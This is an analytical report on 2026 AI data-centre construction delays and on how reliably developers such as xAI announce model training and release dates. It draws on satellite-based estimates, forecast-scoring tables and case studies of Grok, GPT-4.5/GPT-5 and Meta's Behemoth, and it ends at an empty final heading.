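Three estimates from 2026 led to headlines that up to half of the year's data centres would be late.

On 17 April, with more than eight months of the year left, the Financial Times published SynMax's forecast that nearly 40 percent of American data centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Delfineo's summary of the article, *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax checked images for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compared them with company statements, permits and interviews.

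Whether a project counts as delayed also depends on whose opening date the analyst uses. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) compared construction with either the date a company had given investors or the date tracked by IIR Energy, a data provider. If SynMax used the same definition in April, some of the 40 percent may be late only by IIR Energy's dates.

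The second estimate, that 30 to 50 percent of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 would probably be late, dates from February. Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research firm, published it then, based on 777 data centres with 190 gigawatts of planned capacity, 16 gigawatts of it due in 2026. On 27 July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same range for the same data centres, citing the energy intelligence firm Currence. The July article therefore isn't evidence that the outlook was unchanged after five months.

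Sightline Climate's estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity will be late also fits poorly with its own construction data. Only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction in February, and up to 11 showed no sign of it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If the estimate is right, 8 to 11 gigawatts will open on time, so 3 to 6 gigawatts would have to go from no visible construction to operation in ten months. Sightline Climate puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months. Either the firm expected exceptionally fast construction, or it had missed some projects already under way.

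The third estimate comes from the investment bank Jefferies, which shared a research note with The Register in June. Jefferies counted 24 gigawatts of American capacity scheduled for 2026 and found only 12 gigawatts under construction. Substantial construction had not begun on as much as 80 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. Some of those projects may still be on schedule, since a project due in 2028 may not need to start until 2027. The planned total may also include some capacity twice, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026).

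| Estimate | Area | Unit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World, sites over 50 MW | Capacity | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% |
| SynMax, April | United States | Projects | More than three months late | Nearly 40% at risk |
| Jefferies, June | United States | Capacity | Not yet under construction | 50% |

Sightline Climate and SynMax can disagree about whether the same project is late. A data centre due in November 2026 that opens in January 2027 is late for Sightline Climate but not for SynMax, while the reverse is true of one due in February 2026 that opens in July. The result also depends on whether projects or capacity are counted, because a 50 MW building counts as much as a gigawatt campus in a count of projects. Sightline Climate's announcement gave percentages of capacity, but *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) and *Data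 centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (Semafor, 2026) mistakenly applied them to projects.

The estimated share of projects that will open late may depend most on which projects are counted. SynMax wrote in April that developers had claimed 2026 openings for nearly 600 American projects totalling over 30 gigawatts, and that about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, were likely to open that year. By that count, two thirds would miss the year, but the Financial Times reported a figure of 40 percent from SynMax in the same month. The list of nearly 600 presumably includes many announcements that SynMax never considered serious.

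Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline Climate tracks mostly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip, and that just two of the largest cloud companies have more than 5 gigawatts under construction between them. SynMax's data support their point about coverage. Axios, citing Sightline Climate, reports that nearly 6 gigawatts opened worldwide in 2025, whereas SynMax counts about 11 gigawatts in the United States alone.

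SemiAnalysis, which sells a forecast that competes with Sightline Climate's, has weaker evidence that the market is on schedule than it has for its criticism of Sightline. Its forecast for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America changed by only about 1 percent in six months. This doesn't show that developers kept their announced dates, because SemiAnalysis had already set aside many of those dates as unrealistic.

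Observers who agree that announcements are unreliable still disagree about how much capacity will open. In July, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* challenged a SemiAnalysis forecast that 21 gigawatts would open in the United States in 2026. About 2 of the 21 gigawatts were on land that had not been cleared, and several more would have to open unusually early. SynMax found that projects already under construction were generally on schedule and that most of the delay occurred before land clearing. It also claimed to have predicted 14 to 16 gigawatts consistently since January, but its April report put the figure at 10.

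### Shackelford County

The Financial Times used a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, as a prominent example of delay. The developer Vantage is building the 1,200-acre campus for Oracle, which will equip it with chips for OpenAI. The plan is for ten buildings with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2 gigawatts of facility power by Epoch AI's estimate. Images from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. Epoch AI's image from 14 April showed workers putting a roof on the building there.

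Epoch AI reports that Vantage promised only the first building by late 2026, and expects the full campus in the last quarter of 2028. Tom's Hardware instead gave a delivery date in the second half of 2026 for what it called the entire project. If that were right, the campus would have been far behind schedule. Epoch AI also notes that delivery means handing the completed building to the tenant, and that the data centre may not be fully operational by then.

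SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, and that comparable projects suggested late 2027. The earlier date agrees with Vantage's. It is also compatible with Epoch AI's rule of 150 days from a completed roof to operation, because a roof completed by the end of May would imply operation from late October, if cooling and the on-site gas plant were ready. Late 2027 would be right only if the interior or the power supply took about a year longer than the rule implies.

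OpenAI told the Financial Times that its construction was "on schedule", and Oracle said that each data centre it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". The images of Shackelford were consistent with these statements, since the first building could still meet its date. Oracle's claim was much harder to defend for New Mexico, where the state had postponed its permit review more than three weeks earlier. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy also denied any delay at its Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. It had one building under construction there, due in October according to regulatory filings.

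In early December 2026, Vantage still had a few weeks to deliver the first building at Shackelford on time. Shackelford's absence from the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data on 30 November is not evidence of a delay, because the smallest of the five had 636 MW of IT power and one of Shackelford's ten buildings would have about 140 MW.

### When the plan changes

OpenAI and Oracle began discussing an expansion of the Abilene site from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts in mid-2025. They abandoned it in early 2026 after disputes over financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts, according to Sightline Climate. OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle stayed in place. Microsoft then partnered with the site's builder, Crusoe, on an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

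OpenAI will not open the expansion at all, so the decision was a change of plan rather than a delay. Whether it ends up with less capacity depends on the replacement sites. Total American capacity may not fall, since Microsoft plans to use the neighbouring land. The original eight buildings did run late, but for separate reasons.

Microsoft had earlier cut its data centre expansion for 2025 and 2026. The Decoder attributes the cuts to the end of Microsoft's exclusive partnership with OpenAI and weak demand for its own AI products. SemiAnalysis calls this period the "Big Pause". New construction stagnated, but Microsoft kept buying chips and expanding its total capacity, so an observer who watched only for new building sites would have overestimated the slowdown.

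In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects the second quarter of 2028. The later estimate could reflect slower work, a larger design or better information, so the revision alone doesn't show that Microsoft paused construction.

### Microsoft's late suppliers

In autumn 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said spending on AI infrastructure was below expectations because some suppliers were late. Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The suppliers, which Microsoft did not name, were neoclouds (young companies that mainly rent out AI chips).

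The data company Aterio identified two likely candidates. One is IREN, which is building four data centres in Texas under a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. A satellite image from 21 October showed that one of them, Horizon 4, still lacked backup generators and cooling equipment, so it might not be ready by the end of the year. IREN had already admitted that equipment shortages had delayed Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August.

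The other candidate is Nebius, which has a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. Its builder in New Jersey, DataOne, had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose, and then for the fuel cells meant to replace them. Aterio estimates about 140 MW could slip into 2027. In September, regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without the necessary permits.

Hood's disclosure and Aterio's images support each other. Hood disclosed that suppliers were late and how much this changed Microsoft's spending, while the images showed what was missing at particular sites. Neither source links a particular building to a share of the $5 billion, and other suppliers contributed to Microsoft's difficulties. In October, for example, Microsoft reduced its contract with the neocloud Nscale because of delays in getting power.

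Aterio's analysis is weaker evidence because it came after the disclosure, and an analyst who already knows that some suppliers are late can usually find an unfinished building. But SynMax had already warned in June that Microsoft's timelines were the most aggressive compared with what SynMax's images showed. The same month, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that delays at the Nebius site were continuing.

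SemiAnalysis closely followed the first phase of DataOne's data centre. In March 2025, DataOne planned to have 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis' images suggest that the first 25 MW arrived around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. The shell went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. In September an executive claimed that the whole building was about to be delivered, but an image taken on 15 December showed that cooling units for the second 25 MW were still missing. Even so, the 50 MW took only 10 or 11 months, which is fast for the industry.

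Financial statements alone may not show delays like these. Moody's points out that some leases start rent on a fixed date or make the tenant pay for delays. A developer may then collect rent on schedule for a building that its tenant cannot yet use.

### How Epoch AI's forecasts turned out

Outside forecasters can be too optimistic as well. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month when each of five American sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. The outcomes below use Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene to convert them to facility power. For Microsoft and Meta, where either ratio could apply, the table shows both results.

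| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | About 750 MW on 9 February, 1,090 MW on 23 March | One to two months late |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | About 690 MW on 6 April, 1,320 MW on 15 June | Two to four months late |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 760 to 890 MW on 30 November | At least eight months late |
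| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 810 to 950 MW on 30 November | Not comparable |
| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July 2026 | About 1,150 MW by 1 November | Up to four months late |

Three of the five sites reached a gigawatt, all probably later than forecast. Epoch AI's forecasts may have been too optimistic because they relied partly on schedules from the companies' permit applications. By January, Epoch AI had moved its forecast for Colossus 2 to May.

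The clearest miss is Fayetteville, a Georgia site that Microsoft calls Fairwater Atlanta. Microsoft announced its grand opening on 12 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). Later, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* still put the site at 321 MW of IT power and judged from equipment around Building 4 that testing there was unfinished. The estimate had risen to 636 MW by July 2026 and was the same at the end of November. Epoch AI had warned that the site would only just reach a gigawatt. Its estimates of IT power can be off by a factor of 1.4, so the site may have reached it.

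Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, can't be scored fairly because Epoch AI changed its definition of the site in April 2026, removing five data centres and the first tent building. To reach a gigawatt by the end of November, the original site would have needed only about 50 MW of facility power from those buildings at a ratio of 1.4, or about 190 MW at 1.2. It may therefore have reached a gigawatt, but the current figures don't show when.

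The other outcomes are less certain than their dates make them appear. Epoch AI made both the forecasts and the estimates used to score them, and several of the estimates are based on assumptions about construction times. It inferred the March opening at New Carlisle from how long earlier buildings had taken. For Abilene, the estimate of 824 MW of IT power is dated 1 November, and Epoch AI had predicted in April that the last two buildings would open in November. The date could be an old forecast that Epoch AI never replaced with an observation.

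Epoch AI was more accurate about Colossus 2's computing capacity. In November 2025 it predicted that the site would be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. On 30 November 2026 it ranked the site first, with an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power.

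## Announced training dates against what was released

On 25 May 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that a Grok model with 1.5 trillion parameters "has finished training" (post reproduced in РБК-Україна, *Маск готує реліз Grok V9-Medium*, 2026). He added that fine-tuning was under way, reinforcement learning would begin in a few days and the public release was two to three weeks away. The model came out in July.

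Satellite images can show when a data center's roof is finished but not when a training run is, so outsiders usually have only the developer's word until the product is released. Musk posts about Grok's training unusually often, and he gives model sizes, training stages and dates. His posts are therefore the best public record for testing how accurate announced training dates are.

### Twelve announced dates for Grok

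The table measures each slip from the last day of the period Musk named, so a model promised in "2 to 3 weeks" counts as late only after the third week. It gives a range where the exact date of the event is unknown.

| Date of statement | Model as described | Promised event and date | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grok 3 | Release by December 2024 | Released February 2025 | 1–2 months |
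| 2025 | Grok 5 | Release by end of 2025 | Unreleased in early December 2026 | At least 11 months |
| November 2025 | Grok 5, 6 trillion parameters | Release in first quarter of 2026 | Unreleased in early December 2026 | At least 8 months |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.4, 1 trillion | Release in early May | No known release | Apparently dropped |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.5, 1.5 trillion | Release in late May | Released in first half of July | 4–7 weeks |
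| 25 May 2026 | V9-Medium, 1.5 trillion | Release by 15 June | Released in first half of July as Grok 4.5 | 2–5 weeks |
| 18 July 2026 | Grok 4.6, 2 trillion | "Initial training" complete by 26 July | Complete at some point before release | Unknown, at most 17 days |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.6, 2 trillion | Release in August | Released 12 August | None |
| Before 12 September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Release on 12 September | Released between 14 September and 24 October | 2 days to 6 weeks |
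| 14 September 2026 | Grok 4.8, 2.5 trillion | Training complete and reinforcement learning started by 20 September | In reinforcement learning on 10 November | Up to 7 weeks |
| 10 November 2026 | Grok 4.8 | Limited rollout by 15 November | In reported beta testing by 29 November | 0–2 weeks |
| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 | Better than Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months" | Not yet due | Open |

The first row comes from Fortune (2024), which quotes Musk telling the podcaster Jordan Peterson that he hoped to release Grok 3 by December.

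Grok 5 has the longest history. *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025) mentions a launch planned for the end of 2025 but doesn't say who announced it or when. In November 2025, Musk told investors at a Baron Capital conference that the model was in training and would launch in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, written during SpaceX's public share offering in June 2026, says Musk had promised a launch in the first quarter and hadn't mentioned a date since. Basenor's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades*, a vendor's blog post, reports a later target of the second or third quarter. The post cites only unnamed reports, and Omni's account suggests that the target didn't come from Musk, so the table omits it.

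The last row is more a prediction about quality than a release date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk expected Grok 5 to overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within two or three months. If we treat that as a release date, it falls between 10 January and 10 February 2027, more than a year after the original target.

The April rows come from weaker sources. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* describes a roadmap with Grok 4.4 in early May and Grok 4.5 three weeks later. A blog post by the software company MindStudio also puts Grok 4.5 in late May. Only the Grok 4.4 Guide (2026), an anonymous website, gives the exact day the Grok 4.4 promise was made, 18 April.

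The evidence for the one promise Musk clearly kept also has a weakness. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports Musk's statement that the 2-trillion-parameter model would finish initial training the following week, but also that xAI had not announced a release date. The August target comes from Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model*, which attributes it only loosely to Musk.

### Short-range and long-range promises

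Five of the short-range promises, made up to about six weeks ahead, concern a release whose date is at least roughly known. Their median delay is between 2 days and about 5 weeks. Two of the five concern the same model, Grok 4.5, and excluding the earlier one puts the median between 1 day and about 3 weeks. Both calculations omit Grok 4.4 because it was never released, so its delay can't be measured. Omitting it makes the record look better than it is.

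Musk missed all three long-range release dates, the one for Grok 3 by one to two months and the two for Grok 5 by at least eight and eleven months. Three dates for two models are too few to show that slips grow with the length of the forecast. Grok 3, promised about five months ahead, slipped by roughly as much as Grok 4.5 did from its April date. Without Grok 5, the difference between short-range and long-range slips mostly disappears.

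The evidence that Musk's release dates run late is stronger than the evidence for how late they run. He missed release dates for five models (Grok 3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7 and 5), kept one for Grok 4.6, and released nothing early. If a model that missed its date were equally likely to be early or late, all five would be late about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because one person made all the promises, a problem with one model can delay the next, and journalists write more about missed dates than about kept ones.

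It is hard to draw a rule of thumb from these cases. Doubling Musk's estimate would have worked for Grok 4.5, which took five to eight weeks instead of "2 to 3 weeks". Doubling the interval for Grok 4.6 would have given a release date in October, but the model arrived on 12 August.

On 28 June 2026, Musk also said that new models "completely trained from scratch" would come out every month for the rest of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). Grok 4.5 came out in July, Grok 4.6 in August, and Grok 4.7 in September or October. Grok 4.8 was still in testing at the end of November. Even if all three released models count as trained from scratch, there were only three general releases in five months.

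### Which training was finished

In the May post, Musk used "finished training" to mean that pretraining was over, since he then listed two stages of training still to come. In July he spoke of "initial training". In November he wrote of Grok 4.8 that "Training (aka pre-training) is done", as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. His usage is fairly consistent, but it differs from the ordinary meaning, and headlines tend to drop the qualification.

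Grok 4.8 shows how much the score can depend on what "training" includes. On 14 September Musk said that the model would complete training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). On 10 November he reported that pretraining was done and reinforcement learning was in progress, without saying when the first had ended or the second had begun. Pretraining may have ended on time in September, but if "training" includes reinforcement learning, the model was still unfinished and at least seven weeks late when he gave that update.

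Judging by Musk's comments, reinforcement learning probably started several weeks after the promised date of mid-September. He said that engineers had rewritten all of the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, which "took some extra time", and that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning. He also said that test scores were only starting to climb.

Grok 4.7 also ran into trouble after pretraining. IT之家 reports that the likely cause was a penalty on long answers during reinforcement learning. Engineers had set the penalty too high, and the model learned to give up early on difficult tasks and to check its work carelessly. The known causes of delay for both models arose in post-training, so an outsider could not have foreseen them even with an exact count of the chips at Colossus 2.

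"Released" is also ambiguous. On 9 June Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gave mid-June as the target for V9-Medium, the 1.5-trillion-parameter model. A day later Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reported that xAI had begun putting the model into Tesla cars and the social network X, which would have put Musk a few days ahead of his target. But on 28 June he announced that the model was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, and NDTV Profit still described the older half-trillion-parameter model as the one serving users on X. Musk's account is the better evidence, since he had nothing to gain from understating the rollout.

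The November promise for Grok 4.8 covered only some users of Grok Bot, an assistant that can carry out tasks. Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Musk didn't mention the main Grok app or Tesla cars, although its headline says only that the model arrives this week. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported secondhand on 29 November that several variants were in testing through Grok Bot, with no date for general release. An observer could fairly record this as either a kept promise or a model still unreleased.

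### Names and sizes that change

To check whether a promise was kept, an observer has to decide which later model it referred to. V9-Medium was an internal name, and NDTV Profit's report of the June post links it to Grok 4.5. Without that link, an observer could not check the May promise against a release.

Grok 4.4 is harder to match to a release. It was supposed to have 1 trillion parameters, but xAI's known releases jump from half a trillion to 1.5 trillion. NDTV Profit described the half-trillion model as still serving X in late June, which also suggests that no larger model had replaced it. xAI may have cancelled the 1-trillion run, kept the result for internal use or continued training it under another name. We can't tell from the table which of these happened, and each would mean something different for the company's progress.

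In November 2025 Musk described Grok 5 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, but by April 2026 the name referred to a 10-trillion-parameter model, according to the blogger alby13 (2026). LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026) reports that xAI announced on 6 January that Grok 5 was "currently in training", but by April nobody outside the company could tell whether that run was still going. If xAI replaced the 6-trillion-parameter model with a larger one, the delay of at least eight months is based on a promise about the smaller model, even though the model still awaiting release is the larger one.

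alby13 also reports that xAI was training seven models at Colossus 2 at once in April, and that Musk expected pretraining of the largest to take about two months. If that run was under way by 11 April, the date of alby13's post, it should have ended by mid-June. In November Musk still put Grok 5 two or three months away. The run may have gone slowly because it shared chips with the other six, engineers may have restarted it, or it may have ended on time and been followed by a long period of post-training. A statement that "training is going well" could have been true of any of the seven.

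### Developers who announce less

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say when a training run starts or ends. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic introduced Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. These release dates don't show when training started or finished, so outsiders can't tell whether the training runs were late.

When OpenAI does announce plans in advance, it usually names a release and gives only a rough date. On 4 April 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini would come out in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 in a few months. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April and GPT-5 on 7 August. Both releases matched the announced timing, although "a few months" covers a wide range of dates.

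The time between training and release also varies too much for an outsider to infer from a launch date when training ended. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's main training run ended between about August and October 2024, and OpenAI released the model in late February 2025, roughly four to six months later. Grok 4.6 launched 17 to 23 days after the promised end of its initial training. A developer may also hold back a finished model for reasons unrelated to training. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after the US government asked for more testing, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*.

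DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published after training, gives the number of chip-hours used but not the dates of the run. On 2,048 chips, those hours amount to about 57 days. DeepSeek released the model on 26 December 2024, so training must have begun by about 30 October if all of it ran on that many chips.

Musk's long list of missed dates is poor evidence that xAI is less punctual than its competitors, because Anthropic may have had equally long delays without disclosing them.

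### What can confirm a start or a finish

Outside evidence seldom gives the date of a training run, but it can set limits on it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip installation | A run on those chips began no earlier | Whether it began then, or months later |
| Statement in a prospectus | The company said, at legal risk, that a model was in training on that date | Stage, start and expected finish |
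| Knowledge cut-off, the date of the newest material a model learned from | Some training took place after that date | How long after |
| Model documentation | Type of chip, and sometimes chip-hours | Calendar dates, in most cases |
| Public release | The released version's training had ended | How long before, and whether training continues on the next version |

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus is the strongest evidence that Grok 5 was in training then, but it is little help in checking the schedule. Omni noted that SpaceX was carrying out the largest share sale in history while no outsider knew when its next major model would be released.

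A model's knowledge cut-off does not reliably show when it was trained. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cut-off for GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI estimates that training began around May 2024, about seven months later. The cut-off can be much earlier than the training run because a developer has to collect and filter the data before pretraining. It can also be later than most of the run if engineers add recent material near the end. The source of a stated cut-off matters too, since the Grok 4.4 Guide advertises training data "through April 2026" for a model that apparently never came out.

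A developer's description of its hardware is more useful when the chips have a known arrival date. SpaceX said it had trained Grok 4.5 on "tens of thousands" of GB300 chips, according to Republic World. iXBT reported in August that the company's documents list 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s that were still planned. The GB200s made up the first cluster at Colossus 2, so the first GB300s there probably belong to the expansion that Epoch AI dates to 6 April. Musk declared pretraining finished on 25 May, which would leave 49 days for pretraining on those GB300s.

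In that time, 90,000 GB300s running at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation would have performed about 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than the estimate for Grok 4. This result assumes that no racks were running before April, though some may have been, since a cluster can come into service in stages. It also assumes that SpaceX's statement does not cover the reinforcement learning that followed in June, though the statement may refer partly or entirely to that stage.

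### Chips as an earliest possible date

The same reasoning can test a promised date before it arrives. In early September 2024, Fortune described Grok 3's training on the Memphis cluster as still to come. The cluster had about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI later estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 134 days at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation. A run that began on 3 September would have ended in mid-January 2025.

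xAI doubled the cluster in another 92 days, according to the figures Buntz gives. If the new chips joined the same run as soon as they arrived, it could have ended in late December. Either way, a release by December left almost no time for post-training, and February was a realistic date. The calculation has the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI's estimate of the compute depends partly on how long training took. In July 2024 an observer would have had to guess the size of the run.

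The size of Grok 5's training run is still a guess, so the next table uses two sizes. The smaller matches the estimate for Grok 4, and the larger extends the usual growth in training compute to July 2026. The calculation starts on 17 January 2026 with the first cluster at Colossus 2 and adds chips on the dates Epoch AI gives for the site's expansion in April and June. The assumptions are again 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation.

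| Size of run | Earliest finish with all chips | Earliest finish with half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | About 10 March 2026 | About 20 April 2026 |
| 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP | Late June 2026 | End of August 2026 |

Under these assumptions, a model of the larger size could not have come out in the first quarter of 2026. Even with every chip at Colossus 1 added from the middle of November 2025, the total would have reached only about 2×10²⁷ FLOP by the end of March. So if Musk had a run of that size in mind when he spoke to investors, his date was already impossible, unless xAI did most of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format. If Grok 5 was closer to Grok 4 in compute, the chips were not the obstacle. We can't tell how much compute Grok 5 needed from its parameter count, because xAI has not said how many of the parameters each token uses or how many tokens the model is trained on.

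Musk estimated two months for pretraining. In 60 days, all the chips at Colossus 2 in early April could have performed about 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP, a little over twice the figure for Grok 4. Seven models were sharing the site, so the 10-trillion-parameter model must have received less than that, unless its run lasted longer or used chips elsewhere.

This method requires the date on which chips started working, and announced dates are a poor substitute. Dünya's *Musk yapay zekâ yarışında çip ordusu kuruyor* reports that in late September 2026 Musk counted 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and said that 220,000 more would follow within a week, another 220,000 in November and a final 220,000 by the end of December if all went well. Epoch AI's estimate for 30 November corresponds to about 580,000 chips. Either the first addition was at least eight weeks late or Epoch AI had not yet counted it. Anyone relying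 on Musk's schedule would assume 990,000 chips by the end of November and expect a large training run to take little more than half as long as it would on 580,000.

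## What a reported delay says about progress

A delay can mean different things about a developer's capability depending on its cause, which developers often don't disclose. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than the version already on sale. Grok 5 has been late for most of the year, and outsiders can't tell whether the cause is a chip shortage, disappointing results or unfinished work.

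### Why models come out late

| Cause | What it implies about capability | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips or power | Little about the developer's methods, though the next model may be later or smaller | Unfinished buildings, permit problems, late suppliers |
| Disappointing results | The developer may have nothing much better than its current product | Repeated training runs, a smaller model released instead, changes in the team |
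| Software work | Usually a temporary problem, with the quality of the finished model unknown | A specific technical explanation, then a release soon after the fix |
| Safety hold | A model exists and may be stronger than anything on sale | A named fault, test results, access for selected users |
| Government request | A model exists and was close to release | Confirmation from officials, then a quick release |
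| Commercial timing | A model exists, and the developer expects to gain by waiting | Test results much older than the launch |

The causes of a delay can overlap. A developer with too few chips runs fewer experiments and may choose worse methods, so late data centres can make a model worse as well as delay it.

A developer's own explanation for a delay is weak evidence, because the developer has an incentive to give a flattering one. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed its open model, whose weights anyone would be able to download, for the second time. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. That is a good reason for extra caution, but OpenAI released the model in early August, and a delay of a few weeks would fit fixing ordinary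 problems with the model just as well as safety testing.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On 20 December 2024 the Wall Street Journal published *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), an article on OpenAI's GPT-5 project, code-named Orion. The project had been going for more than 18 months, and unnamed sources said Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024. The article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, describes at least two large training runs, each lasting months, with new problems each time. It also suggests that the world might not contain enough data to make the model smart enough, which Techzine emphasized in its headline, *Too little data in the world to fuel GPT-5*.

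Many readers concluded that scaling, the practice of improving models by training larger ones on more data, had stalled.

Later events support the article's account of the project. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and it did so later that month. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-4.5's main training run began around May 2024, that run could not have produced a model by the middle of the year. In that case, Microsoft's expectation was either based on an earlier run that failed or unrealistic from the start.

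The length of the delay depends on which model counts as the promised one. GPT-4.5 came out about eight months after mid-2024, and the model OpenAI eventually named GPT-5 came out about 13 months after mid-2024.

Checking whether AI progress in general had stalled requires a measure that covers different kinds of models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The top score rose from 136.6 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to 142.7 on 17 December with the full o1, and to 150.0 on 7 August 2025 with GPT-5.

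| Period | Rise in points | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September to 17 December 2024 | 6.1 | 96 | 23.2 |
| 17 December 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 7.3 | 233 | 11.4 |
| 12 September 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 13.4 | 329 | 14.9 |

Whether progress appears to slow after the Journal's article depends on the start date. Counting from 17 December gives 11 points a year, half the rate of the previous three months, but the record jumped that day. If the record had not risen between September and that jump, it was still 136.6 on 16 December, and counting from then would give about 21 points a year.

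The index does not show a stall over any of these periods. Three scores are too few to say whether progress slowed somewhat, because the record rises in steps when a model comes out, and the choice of start date can nearly double the rate.

OpenAI was already selling reasoning models when the article appeared, and all three of these scores came from them. The delay was good evidence that OpenAI had trouble getting a much better model from larger pretraining. Epoch AI's later conclusion that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 supports this. But the delay revealed little about what OpenAI could achieve by other methods.

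### Meta's Behemoth

In May 2025 the Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the flagship of its Llama family of models. The release had already moved to June, and Meta now expected it in the "fall or later", according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the delay can't be measured against an announced schedule. The press reported both the plan and the delay using information from inside the company.

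The report was still a sign of real trouble, mainly because it gave a specific cause: engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially, and senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Other causes fit less well. Meta had released smaller Llama models in April, so it was able and willing to launch products. It also planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay, though a temporary shortage of chips could.

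Behemoth has had no known public release in the year and a half since. Together with the earlier reports about its performance, this makes disappointing results the most likely explanation. The lack of a release would not prove that on its own, because a company can drop a good model for commercial reasons.

Nusca also linked Meta's difficulties to those of OpenAI and other rivals, whose engineers he said were reaching the limit of the current approach. Less than three months later, GPT-5 set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Behemoth's delay was good evidence about the state of Meta's Llama project, but weak evidence about what its competitors were about to release.

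### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

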